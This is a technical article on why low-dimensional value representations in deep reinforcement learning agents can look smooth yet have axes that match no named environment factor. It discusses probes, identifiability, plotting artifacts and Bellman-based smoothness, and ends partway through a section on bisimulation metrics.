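# Interpretability of learned value manifolds in reinforcement learning: why smooth geometric structure can remain semantically uninterpretable

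## Value functions, representations and what it means for an axis to be interpretable

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, to collect more reward over time. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, and receives a number (the reward) and a new state. In many methods, the agent learns a value function, which estimates how much reward lies ahead from a given state. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes this estimate, first turning each state into a list of numbers called the representation. If the list has only two or three entries, we can plot it, and the plots can look orderly, with the states lying along a thin curve or sheet and the predicted reward changing gradually from one end to the other.

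It is much harder to say what the individual numbers stand for. Todorov and Sabatelli (2026), in *Learning in Low-Dimensional Subspaces*, trained agents of this kind and described the geometry as smooth and coherent, yet concluded that the learned axes "do not correspond to semantically meaningful factors of the environment". Whether that is true, and how to check it, depends on what "correspond" and "factor" mean. Both words have several senses, and a representation's axes can correspond to factors in one sense but not in another.

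### States, rewards and values

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of reaching each next state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A reward that arrives n steps from now is multiplied by γⁿ, so later rewards count for less.

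A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Given a policy, the value of a state is the expected discounted sum of the rewards to come:

V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … , starting from s ]

The action-value Q(s, a) is the same sum for an agent that takes action a first and follows the policy afterwards. For the best possible policy, the values satisfy a recursive relation, the Bellman equation, which ties each state to its successors:

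V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ · E V(s′) ]

For example, suppose an agent can step left or right in a corridor of five cells. Stepping right out of the last cell gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and every other step gives 0. The discount factor is γ = 0.9. The last cell has value 1 because the agent collects the reward on its next step. Stepping right from the cell before it earns nothing immediately but leads to a cell with value 1, so that cell's value is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. From the last cell back to the first, the values are 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and 0.656, so a cell n steps before the last has value V = 0.9ⁿ. The agent can choose a direction by comparing action-values. In the cell with value 0.9, stepping right has Q = 0.9, while stepping left has Q = 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729.

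The discount spreads the single reward out into a slope of values. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, works through a smaller grid of the same type. With γ = 0, only the action that enters the goal has any value. With γ = 1, every action is worth 1 because the agent can always get to the goal later, so the right direction can't be read from the values.

### From the observation to a point on a plot

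A network that estimates value has two parts. The encoder turns the observation into a long list of features z(s), and the head turns features into a value or an action. Todorov and Sabatelli put a bottleneck between them:

h(s) = Bᵀz(s),  V(s) ≈ H(h(s))

Here z(s) has D entries (128 in their Acrobot agent, 512 in their Atari agents), and B is a D × k matrix whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1. They draw B at random before training and keep it fixed while the encoder and the head H learn. The head receives only the k numbers in h(s), so those numbers must contain everything it uses about the state. When k = 2, h(s) is a point in a plane, so it is easy to plot. Each of the k coordinates is an axis, and a direction is any weighted sum of the axes, such as a diagonal in the plane.

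A manifold is a set that looks like ordinary flat space from close up. A circle is a one-dimensional manifold in the plane, because a short enough piece of it is nearly a line. The value manifold of an agent is the set that its representations trace out,

M = { h(s) : s a state that the agent visits },

under the assumption that m ≤ k coordinates are enough to describe M near any of its points. Strictly, a finite cloud of plotted dots is not itself a curve or a sheet, and the word expresses the claim that the dots lie close to one.

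"Smooth" here means that states with nearby representations have similar values. Formally, some constant L satisfies |V(s) − V(s′)| ≤ L · ‖h(s) − h(s′)‖ for every pair of states, where the double bars denote distance. (In mathematics, "smooth" usually also requires derivatives.) For a finite set of states, such an L always exists unless two states with different values have exactly the same representation. Calling the values smooth is therefore informative only when L is not much larger than the range of values divided by the width of the plot. The condition does not refer to any individual axis.

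### Three strengths of correspondence

Let f(s) be a factor, meaning a named variable of the environment such as a position or a joint angle. A representation can encode it in at least three ways.

A factor f(s) is decodable from a representation h(s) if some function g recovers it from all the axes together, f(s) = g(h(s)). It is linearly decodable if a weighted sum of the axes recovers it, f(s) = w·h(s) + b, so that the factor grows steadily along one direction. The representation is axis-aligned if each axis depends on only one factor. To test any of these properties, researchers train a probe, a small model that predicts the factor from the trained representation. The usual score is R², the share of the factor's variance that the probe's predictions explain.

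Acrobot, a standard test problem in which the agent swings up a two-link arm, shows that a factor can be decodable without being linearly decodable. The Farama Foundation's *Acrobot* page, which documents the simulator, lists the cosine and sine of each joint angle among the observations. Suppose a representation kept only the cosine and sine of the first angle. Together they determine the angle, so a flexible probe scores an R² of 1. A linear probe, which predicts the angle from a weighted sum of the two, reaches at most 6/π², or about 0.61, when angles are spread evenly over the full circle. The score also depends on which states are tested. Episodes start with both angles within 0.1 radians of hanging straight down, where the sine nearly equals the angle, so a linear probe trained only on starting states would look nearly perfect.

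Factors can be linearly decodable even when each axis mixes them. In Mountain Car, a car has to climb out of a valley, and the observation consists of its position and velocity. If we rescale both to run from −1 to 1 and call them p and v, an encoder could output h₁ = p + v and h₂ = p − v. Position is half the sum of the two axes and velocity is half the difference, so both can be decoded linearly without error. Yet neither axis represents position or velocity alone. If p and v vary independently and uniformly over their ranges, each axis predicts each factor with an R² of exactly 0.5, the most even mixing possible.

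A stronger form of interpretability does not always imply the weaker ones. Axis alignment, for example, implies linear decodability only if the rescaling is linear. An axis that holds p³ depends only on position p, so it counts as aligned under any definition that allows nonlinear rescaling, but a linear probe on it would reach an R² of only 0.84.

Researchers disagree about how much of this to require. Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning*, test whether the true factors equal A times the network's internal state plus b, for some matrix A and offset b. They also prefer directions that are nearly perpendicular, because a change in one factor then has little effect on the reading of another. They explicitly do not require axis alignment, arguing that there is nothing special about one neuron representing one factor, since a linear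 decoder can isolate the factor anyway.

That argument seems right for the rest of the network, since a head whose first layer is linear can easily undo a rotation. It is less convincing for a person looking at an unlabelled plot, who can find the right rotation only by already having labels for the factor. The interpretation then comes from those labels. Todorov and Sabatelli's conclusion is about axes, so it could be entirely correct even for a representation from which every factor is linearly decodable.

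### Identification

Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris (2025), in *From Pixels to Factors*, give a formal version of the demand on axes. Let the true state consist of K factors s₁, …, s_K and let the encoder output K numbers z₁, …, z_K. The encoder identifies the factors if there are a permutation ρ of the indices 1 to K and invertible functions g₁, …, g_K such that

s_ρ(i) = gᵢ(zᵢ) for every i and every state.

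Their proofs also require each gᵢ and its inverse to be differentiable. The permutation is there because the order of the factors is arbitrary. The functions gᵢ allow a change of units, a flipped sign, or a scale that stretches in some places and shrinks in others, but they can't map two values of a factor to the same number. An axis that holds the absolute value of p therefore fails, because −0.3 and 0.3 both become 0.3 and no function can recover the sign. The mixed Mountain Car axes also fail, since no function of p + v alone returns p.

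Identification is a property of one trained encoder. A factor is identifiable if the training data and the objective guarantee its identification, so that every optimal solution agrees up to these harmless changes. Without that guarantee, an encoder can still identify a factor by luck, but another training run from a different random start might mix it with other factors.

The definition also requires as many axes as factors. Acrobot has four underlying variables, two angles and two angular velocities, so no training method can make two axes identify all of them. One can still ask whether each axis represents one of the four. A continuous encoder with two outputs cannot even make all four variables decodable, unless the states the agent visits occupy no more than a two-dimensional sheet in the four-dimensional space. That is conceivable for a well-trained agent that repeats nearly the same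 swing every time.

### A factor relative to a vocabulary

If the representation in the corridor example is a single number equal to the value, h = 0.9ⁿ, then n = log h / log 0.9, so this axis identifies the agent's position. It identifies the number of steps to the exit and the value itself equally well, because the three are invertible functions of one another, and the definition treats them as the same factor. A linear probe barely separates them either, since a straight line through the five values predicts n with an R² of 0.996. This ambiguity is harmless in a corridor. In larger environments, the three are no longer all invertible functions of one another, and someone has to choose which of them count as factors.

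Acrobot's state can be described in at least two vocabularies. The raw vocabulary is the set of variables that the simulator stores. A derived vocabulary might include the height of the free end, which the Farama Foundation gives as −cos θ₁ − cos(θ₁ + θ₂), with the episode ending once it exceeds 1. Most people would call an axis that tracked this height meaningful, but it looks entangled when scored against the raw variables because it depends on two angles at once. Even the raw vocabulary is partly a convention. An earlier version of the simulator reported each angle in radians, and the current one reports its sine and cosine, so the observation of the same arm has four entries in the earlier version and six in the current one. An angle in radians jumps from π to −π somewhere on the circle. Sines and cosines avoid this jump but require two numbers per angle.

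Mountain Car has a similar ambiguity. *Revisiting Rainbow* (2020) describes a task in which the car must drive back and forth to build enough momentum to get over the hill, and each step that falls short of the top gives a reward of −1. Mechanical energy, which combines height and speed, is then arguably a better description of progress than position or velocity, and so is the number of steps left. But the step count is a suspect candidate, because when every step has the same reward and both the car and the policy are deterministic, value is just a rescaled count of the remaining steps. Finding "steps to the goal" in a value network then amounts to finding the training target.

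If any derived quantity may count as a factor, then every axis is interpretable, because every axis computes some function of the state and any function can be given a name. Calling an axis interpretable is therefore informative only if the researcher fixes the list of factors before looking at the axes. One principled way to draw up the list is to use a factored Markov decision process, an environment whose transition rule is a product with one term per variable, where each term needs only some of the other variables to predict its own variable's next value. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues start from this structure, which ties the choice of factors to how the environment changes rather than to what people have words for. Todorov and Sabatelli mention semantically meaningful factors but don't provide such a list.

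### The small domains and their factors

Work on these questions repeatedly uses seven small environments, and each simulator provides natural raw terms for describing its states. Acrobot and Mountain Car are motion problems; the Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car* page lists the car's position as ranging from −1.2 to 0.6 and its velocity from −0.07 to 0.07. Freeway is one of the miniature Atari games that Young and Tian (2019) built on a 10 × 10 grid in *MinAtar*. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues use Taxi, FourRooms and DoorKey, which are grid worlds that the agent observes as images. Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional Minecraft, is the largest of the seven. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) chose it for *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* because its symbolic state lets them change one item at a time.

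| Domain | Task | Raw factors | One derived quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | Swing the free end of a two-link arm above a line | Two joint angles, two angular velocities | Height of the free end |
| Mountain Car | Rock back and forth to climb a hill | Position, velocity | Mechanical energy |
| MinAtar Freeway | Cross a road between moving cars | Player's row; position, direction and speed of each car | Rows left to cross |
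| Taxi | Carry a passenger to one of four goals | Taxi's row and column, passenger's row and column, passenger aboard or not, goal | Distance from taxi to passenger |
| FourRooms | Move around a grid of four rooms | Agent's row, column and orientation | Steps to a chosen cell |
| DoorKey | Pick up a key and open a door | Agent's row, column and orientation; status of the key; door open or shut; door's position | Whether the agent can open the door now |
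| Crafter | Survive and complete 22 achievements | Health, food, water, energy, inventory, nearby objects | Achievements still open |

Some of the raw lists are harder to recover than others, partly for reasons unrelated to the representation. In Freeway the player can move only once every three frames, and Young and Tian note that the observation leaves out the timing of movements. An encoder that receives one frame at a time gets no information about that timing, so a probe for it would fail however good the axes were. In DoorKey the image shows the door's position, but that position stays fixed for a whole episode whatever the agent does.

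## Plots of agents that see the world through two or three numbers

Todorov and Sabatelli studied compression, testing how few numbers an agent can pass from encoder to head and still perform as well as an ordinary agent. For a few simple tasks, two or three numbers were enough, which is few enough to plot.

To build the fixed matrix B, they fill an array with Gaussian random numbers and make its columns perpendicular with a QR decomposition. They leave the reward, the loss and the learning algorithm unchanged. They prove that gradient descent through a fixed B updates the map into the bottleneck exactly as it would update an ordinary trainable layer with k outputs and the same starting point.

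B has perpendicular columns to keep training stable. With a plain Gaussian matrix instead, in a simulated walking robot called Humanoid with k = 8, the features grew rapidly in size and performance fell. But perpendicular columns do not make the coordinates of h independent. If all the encoder's features rise and fall together, h₁ and h₂ do too, whatever the angle between the columns of B.

### How few numbers are enough

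The experiments cover five families of environments. Agents trained with DQN (deep Q-network), which learns action-values, on two classic control tasks, CartPole and Acrobot. They trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which learns a policy alongside a value estimate, on MinAtar, four simulated robots, and Meta-World, where one agent learns ten robot-arm tasks together. For five Atari games, they used PQN, a simplified relative of DQN. Each configuration ran with 10 random seeds, and the comparisons use interquartile means (the average over the middle half of the runs) with 95% confidence intervals. All agents used the best settings found for the agent without a bottleneck, so any bias from tuning works against the bottleneck.

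In CartPole and Acrobot, an agent that saw only two numbers matched the ordinary agent's performance. With one number it did clearly worse or failed, and a third number didn't improve performance. In MinAtar, one to three numbers were enough, even though the agent observes an image.

A single number can hold the value of a state, but the failure at k = 1 suggests that a DQN head needs more than that, because it has to compute a separate Q for every action from the same input. The best action can also switch back and forth while the value rises steadily, as it probably does when a two-link arm swings left and right on its way up.

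Harder tasks need more numbers. For each Atari game and each robot, Todorov and Sabatelli show learning curves for one k that is too small and one that is sufficient:

| Task | k too small | k sufficient | Encoder width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix (Atari) | 8 | 128 | 512 |
| Q*bert (Atari) | 8 | 128 | 512 |
| Name This Game (Atari) | 8 | 64 | 512 |
| Battle Zone (Atari) | 4 | 8 | 512 |
| Double Dunk (Atari) | 1 | 2 | 512 |
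| Humanoid (robot) | 6 | 18 | 256 |
| Pusher (robot) | 2 | 16 | 256 |
| HalfCheetah (robot) | 4 | 14 | 256 |
| Reacher (robot) | 2 | 6 | 256 |

These values are examples, and smaller ones might also work. The threshold for Phoenix is above 8 and at most 128, which is a quarter of the encoder's width. Even in nine dimensions, nobody can look at the points directly. In Meta-World, an agent with k = 24 did slightly better than the ordinary one. The tasks with plots are therefore at the easy end of the range, and what the plots show may not carry over to the rest.

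The Double Dunk row also needs caution because the Atari agents apply layer normalisation after the projection. The standard form subtracts the mean of the k numbers and divides by their standard deviation. With k = 1, the result is zero for every state, so the head receives no information about the game and the agent is certain to fail. With k = 2, little more remains than which of the two numbers is larger. If the agents use the standard form, the k = 2 agent matched the ordinary one with roughly one bit per state, which is a reason to doubt that Double Dunk is a demanding test. The Acrobot and Freeway agents, which use DQN and PPO, do not have this problem.

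They also varied the width of the encoder in Humanoid and found little effect on performance. They take this as a sign that the bottleneck, not the encoder, limits what the agent can express. That seems right, but they held k at 8 throughout, and their own examples put Humanoid's threshold between 6 and 18. If k = 8 is already restrictive, a wider encoder can't help much. They also did not measure whether the smallest sufficient k changes with width.

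### The Acrobot and Freeway plots

Todorov and Sabatelli ran trained agents and recorded h at every state, with the Acrobot agent always taking its highest-valued action. With k = 2, the points in both games lie on a thin shape and leave most of the plane empty. The agent's value estimate changes gradually along the shape, and the actions occupy recognisable but partly overlapping regions. A single Acrobot episode moves fairly steadily from the low-value end to the high-value end. A Freeway episode keeps returning to the same parts of the shape as the player waits, gets into position and crosses.

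The overlap between actions probably has different causes in the two games. A greedy DQN agent picks its action from h alone, so two states at exactly the same point must get the same action. The overlap in Acrobot can therefore only come from regions that interleave too finely to tell apart by eye. A PPO agent normally samples its action from a probability distribution, so a single point in Freeway could have several actions.

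The value colours are less independent of the layout than they look, because the value head computes them from h. They show the agent's predictions, not the rewards it later collected. A gradual change of colour shows only that the head's output is not steep in that region, not that the map matches the game.

The two agents play different games and also learn with different algorithms, DQN and PPO, which have different objectives. Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) argue in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* that the objective affects which differences between states a representation ignores. Any difference between the Acrobot and Freeway shapes could therefore come from the task or the algorithm.

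With k = 3, the points stay close to a two-dimensional sheet and spread only slightly along the third coordinate. This spread does not match the value estimates, and Todorov and Sabatelli conclude that the representation of value remains effectively two-dimensional even when a third dimension is available. But a coordinate unrelated to value could still track another identifiable quantity, such as an angular velocity, which colouring the points by value alone can't reveal.

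The k = 3 result also fits poorly with the k = 2 plots. A thin shape in a plane is nearly a one-dimensional curve, yet the same tasks produce a two-dimensional sheet when the agent gets a third number. Either the agent's representation spreads out when it has more room, or "thin" is used more loosely for k = 2 than for k = 3. An estimate of the dimension in each case would help settle this, but the paper doesn't give one.

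Their verdict that the manifolds "remain largely uninterpretable" takes up one sentence of the discussion and is based on looking at plots rather than on measurement. The plots colour points by value, action and time step, but never by a joint angle, a joint velocity or the position of a car. Neither the main text nor the appendices contain a probe, a correlation or any other score that compares an axis with a factor. They used 10 seeds for the performance results but did not compare the manifolds' shapes across seeds. They leave open whether such manifolds could line up with meaningful factors, and suggest studying object-centred networks to find out.

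The thinness gives some reason to believe the observation. On a curve, the distance along it determines both h₁ and h₂, so the two axes can't represent two factors that vary independently, such as an angle and a velocity. At best, each axis is a different measure of position along the curve. One of them could still correspond to something nameable, though. If h₁ rose and fell with the height of the arm's free end, a plot coloured by value would look much the same as if it didn't.

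### Earlier maps, with labels

Ten years earlier, in *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) trained DQN agents on the Atari games Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman. Like Mnih and colleagues in their 2015 paper on DQN, they mapped the network's activity with t-SNE, which arranges high-dimensional points in a plane so that near neighbours stay near. Each map shows 120,000 game states, each represented by 512 numbers from the last hidden layer. They coloured and filtered the points by nameable factors extracted from the game's frames, such as the position of the paddle, the oxygen left in the submarine and the number of bricks remaining.

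Many of the clusters were easy to describe. In Breakout, one group of clusters contains states in which the agent is digging a tunnel through the left side of the wall, and the clusters within the group differ in the ball's position and direction. The value estimate rises as the tunnel nears completion. One cluster contains states in which a bug in the emulator lets the ball through an unfinished tunnel, and the agent gives these the same high values as states with a finished tunnel. In Pacman, the clusters differ in the number of bricks left to eat.

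Seaquest shows that a labelled cluster can reflect a factor the agent makes only limited use of. The player steers a submarine, shoots enemies, and has to pick up divers and surface before the oxygen runs out. The map separates states in which the agent has collected a diver from states in which it hasn't, but collecting a diver does not raise the value estimates, which mostly follow the remaining oxygen and the number of enemies. The agent also sometimes shoots at divers as though they were enemies, and Zahavy and colleagues conclude that it had not understood the concept of collecting them.

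They also give an example, designed by hand, in which a good layout has an axis that nobody would name. An agent in a maze of width L has to reach a ball and come back. The state consists of its position (x, y) and a marker b, which is 0 before it reaches the ball and 1 afterwards. The routes out and back overlap in the maze, which confuses any attempt to group states by position. Their solution is to unfold the maze:

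φ(x, y, b) = (x, y) if b = 0, and (2L − x, y) if b = 1

The outward trip now occupies the left half of the plot and the return trip occupies the right half, so clusters match what the agent is doing. But the horizontal axis is no longer x. Suppose the agent spends equal time at every x on both trips. A linear probe on the horizontal axis would then predict x with an R² of 0, because x rises across the left half and falls by the same amount across the right. A linear probe for b would have an R² of 0.75. A flexible probe would recover x exactly, and b everywhere except at the fold. The layout is orderly, helps explain the policy, and keeps almost all the information about the state, but someone looking for position on the horizontal axis would still call it uninterpretable.

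Extracting factors by hand takes a lot of work, and separate runs of t-SNE can produce different maps. Later work on semantic clustering addresses both problems by building dimension reduction and clustering into the agent's training. The resulting clusters can be meaningful groups of states, but this doesn't make the map's axes meaningful. For example, a reader can recognise a cluster as "tunnel finished" without knowing what changes from left to right across the map.

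Some researchers report agents whose geometry follows named variables. In *Geometry of abstract learned knowledge in deep RL agents* (2024), Mochizuki-Freeman, Kabir and colleagues trained agents on a task that neuroscientists had given to mice. Indiana University's *Behavioral experiments* describes a virtual version in which the agent moves down a corridor, towers appear on the left and right walls, and at the end the agent has to choose the side that had more. No single frame contains the answer, so the agent has to keep a running count. Mochizuki-Freeman and colleagues found that a low-dimensional manifold "spanned by task-relevant variables" could describe the agents' activity.

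This finding is compatible with Todorov and Sabatelli's conclusion, although it sounds like the opposite. If named variables change in an orderly way across a manifold, they can be decoded from a position on it, even if the plot's axes mix them. The towers task also depends on very few variables, mainly the position in the corridor and the difference between the two counts. In a related agent from the same university, part of the order comes from the design, because its recurrent core contains units that become active in sequence as a quantity grows. After training, these units cover the range of the count smoothly.

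*Low-dimensional factorized neural computations underlie risk-adaptive choices* describes an even closer match between an axis and a name, in a game where agents must inflate a balloon for reward without bursting it. In one group of agents, activity followed low-dimensional paths that arced around an axis of balloon size. But balloon size predicts expected reward in this game, so an axis that tracks value would be hard to distinguish from one that tracks size. The corridor in the previous section has the same ambiguity.

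### What PCA, t-SNE and time do to a plot

Some of the order in a plot can come from the method that produced it. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) discuss Shinn's demonstration that PCA can produce oscillations from data that contain none.

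A random walk makes the problem easy to see. Suppose an agent has several hundred features, and at every step each one moves up or down at random, independently of all the others. Over a long run of T steps, the first two components come out close to

PC₁(t) ∝ cos(πt/T),  PC₂(t) ∝ cos(2πt/T)

and the nth component accounts for a share 6/(π²n²) of the variance, which is 61% for the first and 15% for the second. Since cos 2x = 2cos²x − 1, plotting one against the other gives a parabola. Pure noise therefore ends up on a thin, smooth curve that accounts for about 76% of the variance. Colouring the points by time gives an even gradient from one end to the other. In a task where value rises steadily towards a goal, colouring them by value would give a gradient too.

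The Acrobot and Freeway plots don't have this problem, because Todorov and Sabatelli plot the bottleneck's own coordinates and fixed B before the agent collected any data. If the encoder's features were the random walk above, projecting them onto two fixed random directions would give a jagged path, not a parabola.

t-SNE distorts in other ways. It turns the distances in the original space into probabilities that two points are neighbours, using a bell curve around each point. It adjusts the width of each curve so that every point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours. On the map, it uses weights proportional to 1/(1 + d²), where d is the distance between two points, and moves the points around until the two sets of probabilities agree as well as possible. Adjusting the widths evens out dense and sparse regions, so the size of a cluster on the map means little. The distance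 between two well-separated clusters is also unreliable, because the probability that their points are neighbours is close to zero whether they are far apart or very far apart. And because only distances enter the calculation, the finished map fits equally well after any rotation. The axes of a t-SNE map would therefore be meaningless even if each number inside the network stood for exactly one factor.

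We plot a k = 2 bottleneck directly, so none of this applies to it. The axes are the network's own, and the distance between two points is a distance between values that the head receives. This is an advantage over the earlier maps because, if the axes mean nothing, the cause is the agent and not the plotting method. The advantage disappears for Phoenix or Humanoid, where any picture needs another step of dimension reduction.

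Correlation in time affects every plot, including the direct ones. Consecutive game states usually differ only a little, so a continuous encoder places them close together, and an episode appears as a string of neighbouring points whatever the coordinates represent. Zahavy and colleagues point out that clustering methods usually assume independent samples, which game trajectories don't provide. They therefore changed their clustering method to assign each state together with up to seven neighbours on either side in time. This makes the clusters easier to read as stages of play, but it also means that the method itself produces some of the continuity.

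In the Pacman map, a pattern that looks meaningful may only reflect the passage of time. The number of bricks left can only fall as the agent eats them, so colouring the map by that number is close to colouring it by time. The agent also collects the bonus bricks in a nearly fixed order. Anything that changes steadily during an episode would therefore seem to organise the map, and the map alone can't show which of these quantities the network represents.

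Researchers still use smoothness in time as a sign of quality. *Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026) adds a representation-learning loss to agents that learn from each experience as it arrives. The paper offers a t-SNE plot of one sample trajectory as evidence of a better representation, because states that are close in time are also close on the map. The representation may well be better for learning, but the plot only shows that the encoder preserves order in time, which it could do without representing any particular factor.

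Thinness has a similar problem, because the visited states may already form a thin set. *Geometry of Neural Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces* (Tiwari, Gottesman and Konidaris, 2025) studies this possibility for tasks with continuous states and actions. If a trained Acrobot agent repeats nearly the same swing every time, for example, the states it visits form a narrow bundle of paths. Any continuous encoder, even one that discards nothing, would turn a narrow enough bundle into a thin shape. An encoder that keeps only what matters for value could produce the same picture from a much wider set of states. Giving the trained encoder states from all over the state space would help separate the two explanations. If the points still fell on the same thin shape, the encoder would be responsible.

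### One shape, several dimensions

Neuroscientists have plotted brain activity this way for longer, and they disagree about what a low dimension means. From the early 2000s, they found that a few components could account for most of the activity of dozens or hundreds of neurons. More recent recordings from large numbers of neurons in mice suggest that nearly all the neurons are needed to capture the responses fully. Perich (2026), in *Dimensionality*, argues that these results don't conflict, because "dimensionality" has several meanings. The ambient dimension is the number of neurons recorded. The embedding dimension is the number of straight axes needed to contain the activity. The intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to specify a position on the surface the activity lies on.

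Perich gives the example of an article printed on a sheet of paper and folded into an origami crane. The sheet is intrinsically two-dimensional, but the crane takes up three dimensions. PCA would find the shape of the crane, but you have to unfold the paper to read the article. The activity of grid cells, which help rats navigate, also has fewer intrinsic dimensions than it takes up. PCA on hundreds of these cells gives an embedding dimension of about six, while a nonlinear method finds a torus (the surface of a doughnut), whose intrinsic dimension is two.

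An agent's bottleneck size k limits the embedding dimension, but the intrinsic dimension can be lower, and a measure based on straight axes may miss the difference. Todorov and Sabatelli's effective rank is such a measure. They centre the representations, compute the singular values (which measure the spread along perpendicular directions), and count how many they need to reach 99% of the total. They then divide by k to get the fraction of the bottleneck in use. With k = 2, a strip whose spread across is only 2% of its spread along has shares of about 98% and 2%. It needs both directions to reach 99%, so it gets the maximum score of 1, the same as a cloud that fills a disc. They found that fixed orthogonal bottlenecks keep a high effective rank, but a thin curve could also score high, so this result isn't evidence that the two axes carry separate information.

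It is also unclear how much a low dimension reflects the agent rather than the task. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* notes that researchers have generally inferred low dimension from a few principal components and have rarely measured the intrinsic dimension rigorously. In recurrent networks trained on a common set of simple cognitive tasks, the measured activity had about two or three dimensions. The paper attributes this to the simplicity of the tasks. Their key variable is a response angle, which a ring can encode, and extra dimensions come from switching that representation on and off. Acrobot and Freeway are simple too, so thin shapes in their bottlenecks may reflect how little the agent needs to track.

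Smoothness is sometimes part of the definition of a neural manifold. An essay in The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, lists three assumptions behind the term: activity stays on a surface, the surface is smooth and continuous, and it has fewer dimensions than the full population. Someone who adopts this definition has assumed smoothness before plotting anything.

The surface may not have a single dimension. *Exploring the Stratified Space Structure of an RL Game* (2025) reports that the local dimension of a game's latent space, meaning the number of coordinates needed near a given point, varied between clusters. Along an agent's path, it was higher near goal states and in complex situations where the agent seemed unsure how to act. Such a space consists of pieces of different dimension joined together, so it is not a manifold in the strict sense. The plotted points for an Acrobot agent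 could likewise lie near a curve for most of the swing but need an extra coordinate close to the top, and an average dimension over the whole plot would hide the change.

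## Why training on value produces smooth geometry

A map of states coloured by value can look smooth for several reasons. The value head limits how fast predicted value can change between nearby points, and the Bellman equation limits how much it changes from one time step to the next. Some training methods pull states with similar futures or similar values together. The dynamics may also confine the agent to a thin set of states before any network processes them. None of these reasons establishes what an axis represents, though some involve the environment's variables more than others.

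### The head

If the head H is Lipschitz with constant L, meaning that its output never changes by more than L times the distance between its inputs, the earlier condition for smoothness holds automatically for any two states s and t:

|V(s) − V(t)| ≤ L · ‖h(s) − h(t)‖

Standard heads have such a constant. Multiplying by a matrix stretches distances by at most a fixed factor, and the usual ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, never stretches them. When one function feeds into another, the combined function's constant is at most the product of their constants, as *Equivalence Between Wasserstein and Value-Aware Loss for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes in its background section.

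If we colour the points by the network's own value, neighbouring points must have similar colours unless L is large. This holds for every encoder, including one with random weights. Shuffling which state goes to which point would not change the plot, because the colour at a point depends only on H.

A linear head on two numbers makes this concrete. Suppose there are two actions, with

Q(h, left) = 2h₁ + h₂,  Q(h, right) = −h₁ + 2h₂

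The graph of each Q over the (h₁, h₂) plane is a tilted plane with slope √5, or about 2.24. The value is the higher of the two Qs, so its graph consists of two flat pieces that meet in a crease along the line h₂ = 3h₁. Two points 0.1 apart can't differ in value by more than 0.224. Each action has the higher Q on one side of the crease. But Q for the left action rises fastest in the direction (2, 1), which isn't along either axis, and no angle or position appears in the calculation. A head with ReLU layers also produces a value surface made of flat pieces, but many more of them.

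The inequality also limits the encoder, which must place two states with different values at least |V(s) − V(t)| / L apart. With L = 2.24, for example, the first and last cells of the corridor, whose values are 0.656 and 1, must be at least 0.15 apart. Training therefore has to spread states out by value, but it can do so along any direction in which the head's output changes.

### From one time step to the next

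For a deterministic step from s to s′ with reward r, the Bellman equation rearranges to

V(s′) − V(s) = (1 − γ)V(s′) − r

In the corridor, r is 0 until the agent leaves and γ is 0.9, so each step raises the value by a tenth of the next cell's value. From the first cell to the last, these increases are 0.073, 0.081, 0.09 and 0.1. In Mountain Car, every step has a reward of −1, so a state 100 steps from the end has a value of about −63 if γ = 0.99. No single step changes the value by more than 1, which is less than 2% of the total change over those 100 steps. An episode therefore appears as a gradual change of colour, much like the Acrobot episode in the earlier plots.

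A large reward can still make the value change suddenly. When the agent leaves the corridor and collects its reward, the value drops from 1 to 0 in a single step.

The equation involves only rewards and which state follows which. We could replace the picture of each corridor cell with an arbitrary image without changing the correct values.

It also links only states on the same path. Two neighbouring states on different paths need a further condition, which *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) supplies. Suppose that the reward under the policy changes by at most c times the distance between two states, and that one step multiplies that distance by at most κ, including the effect of the policy choosing slightly different actions. If V has Lipschitz constant L, applying the Bellman equation once gives a function with constant c + γκL.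 As long as γκ < 1, repeated application leads to a value function with constant

c / (1 − γκ)

With γ = 0.99, κ has to stay below about 1.01, so the distance between nearby states can grow by only about 1% per step. Unlike the head's inequality, this result refers to the environment's variables, because the distance is between physical states. But it combines all the variables into one distance, and measuring an angle in degrees instead of radians would change both the distance and the constant.

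Smoothness in a named variable is easier to obtain when that variable is an input. Peng and Zhu (2026), in *Acquiring Human-Like Data-Efficient Mechanics Prediction from Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained DQN agents on problems such as finding the curve of fastest descent between two points. They included the endpoint's coordinates in the state and alternated between two or three nearby endpoints during training. These agents predicted accurately over a wider range of endpoints than agents trained on one, which Peng and Zhu attribute to the errors in the Bellman equation changing gradually with the endpoint. The solutions vary smoothly with two nameable quantities, but the researchers supplied those quantities as inputs.

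### Distances based on similar futures

Two states are bisimilar if every action gives the same reward in both and leads, with the same probabilities, to groups of bisimilar states. A tiny change in one probability can destroy this equivalence. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a paper first presented in 2004, therefore replaced it with a distance that shrinks gradually as two states become more alike. Zurek, Chen and Hanna (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics*, write this bisimulation metric as

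d(s, t) = maxₐ [ |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + γ · W_d(P(· | s, a), P(· | t, a)) ]

W_d is the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance, as measured by d, that we have to move probability to turn one distribution of next states into the other. If transitions are deterministic, W_d is the distance d between the two next states. Although d appears on both sides of the equation, only one d satisfies it when γ < 1.

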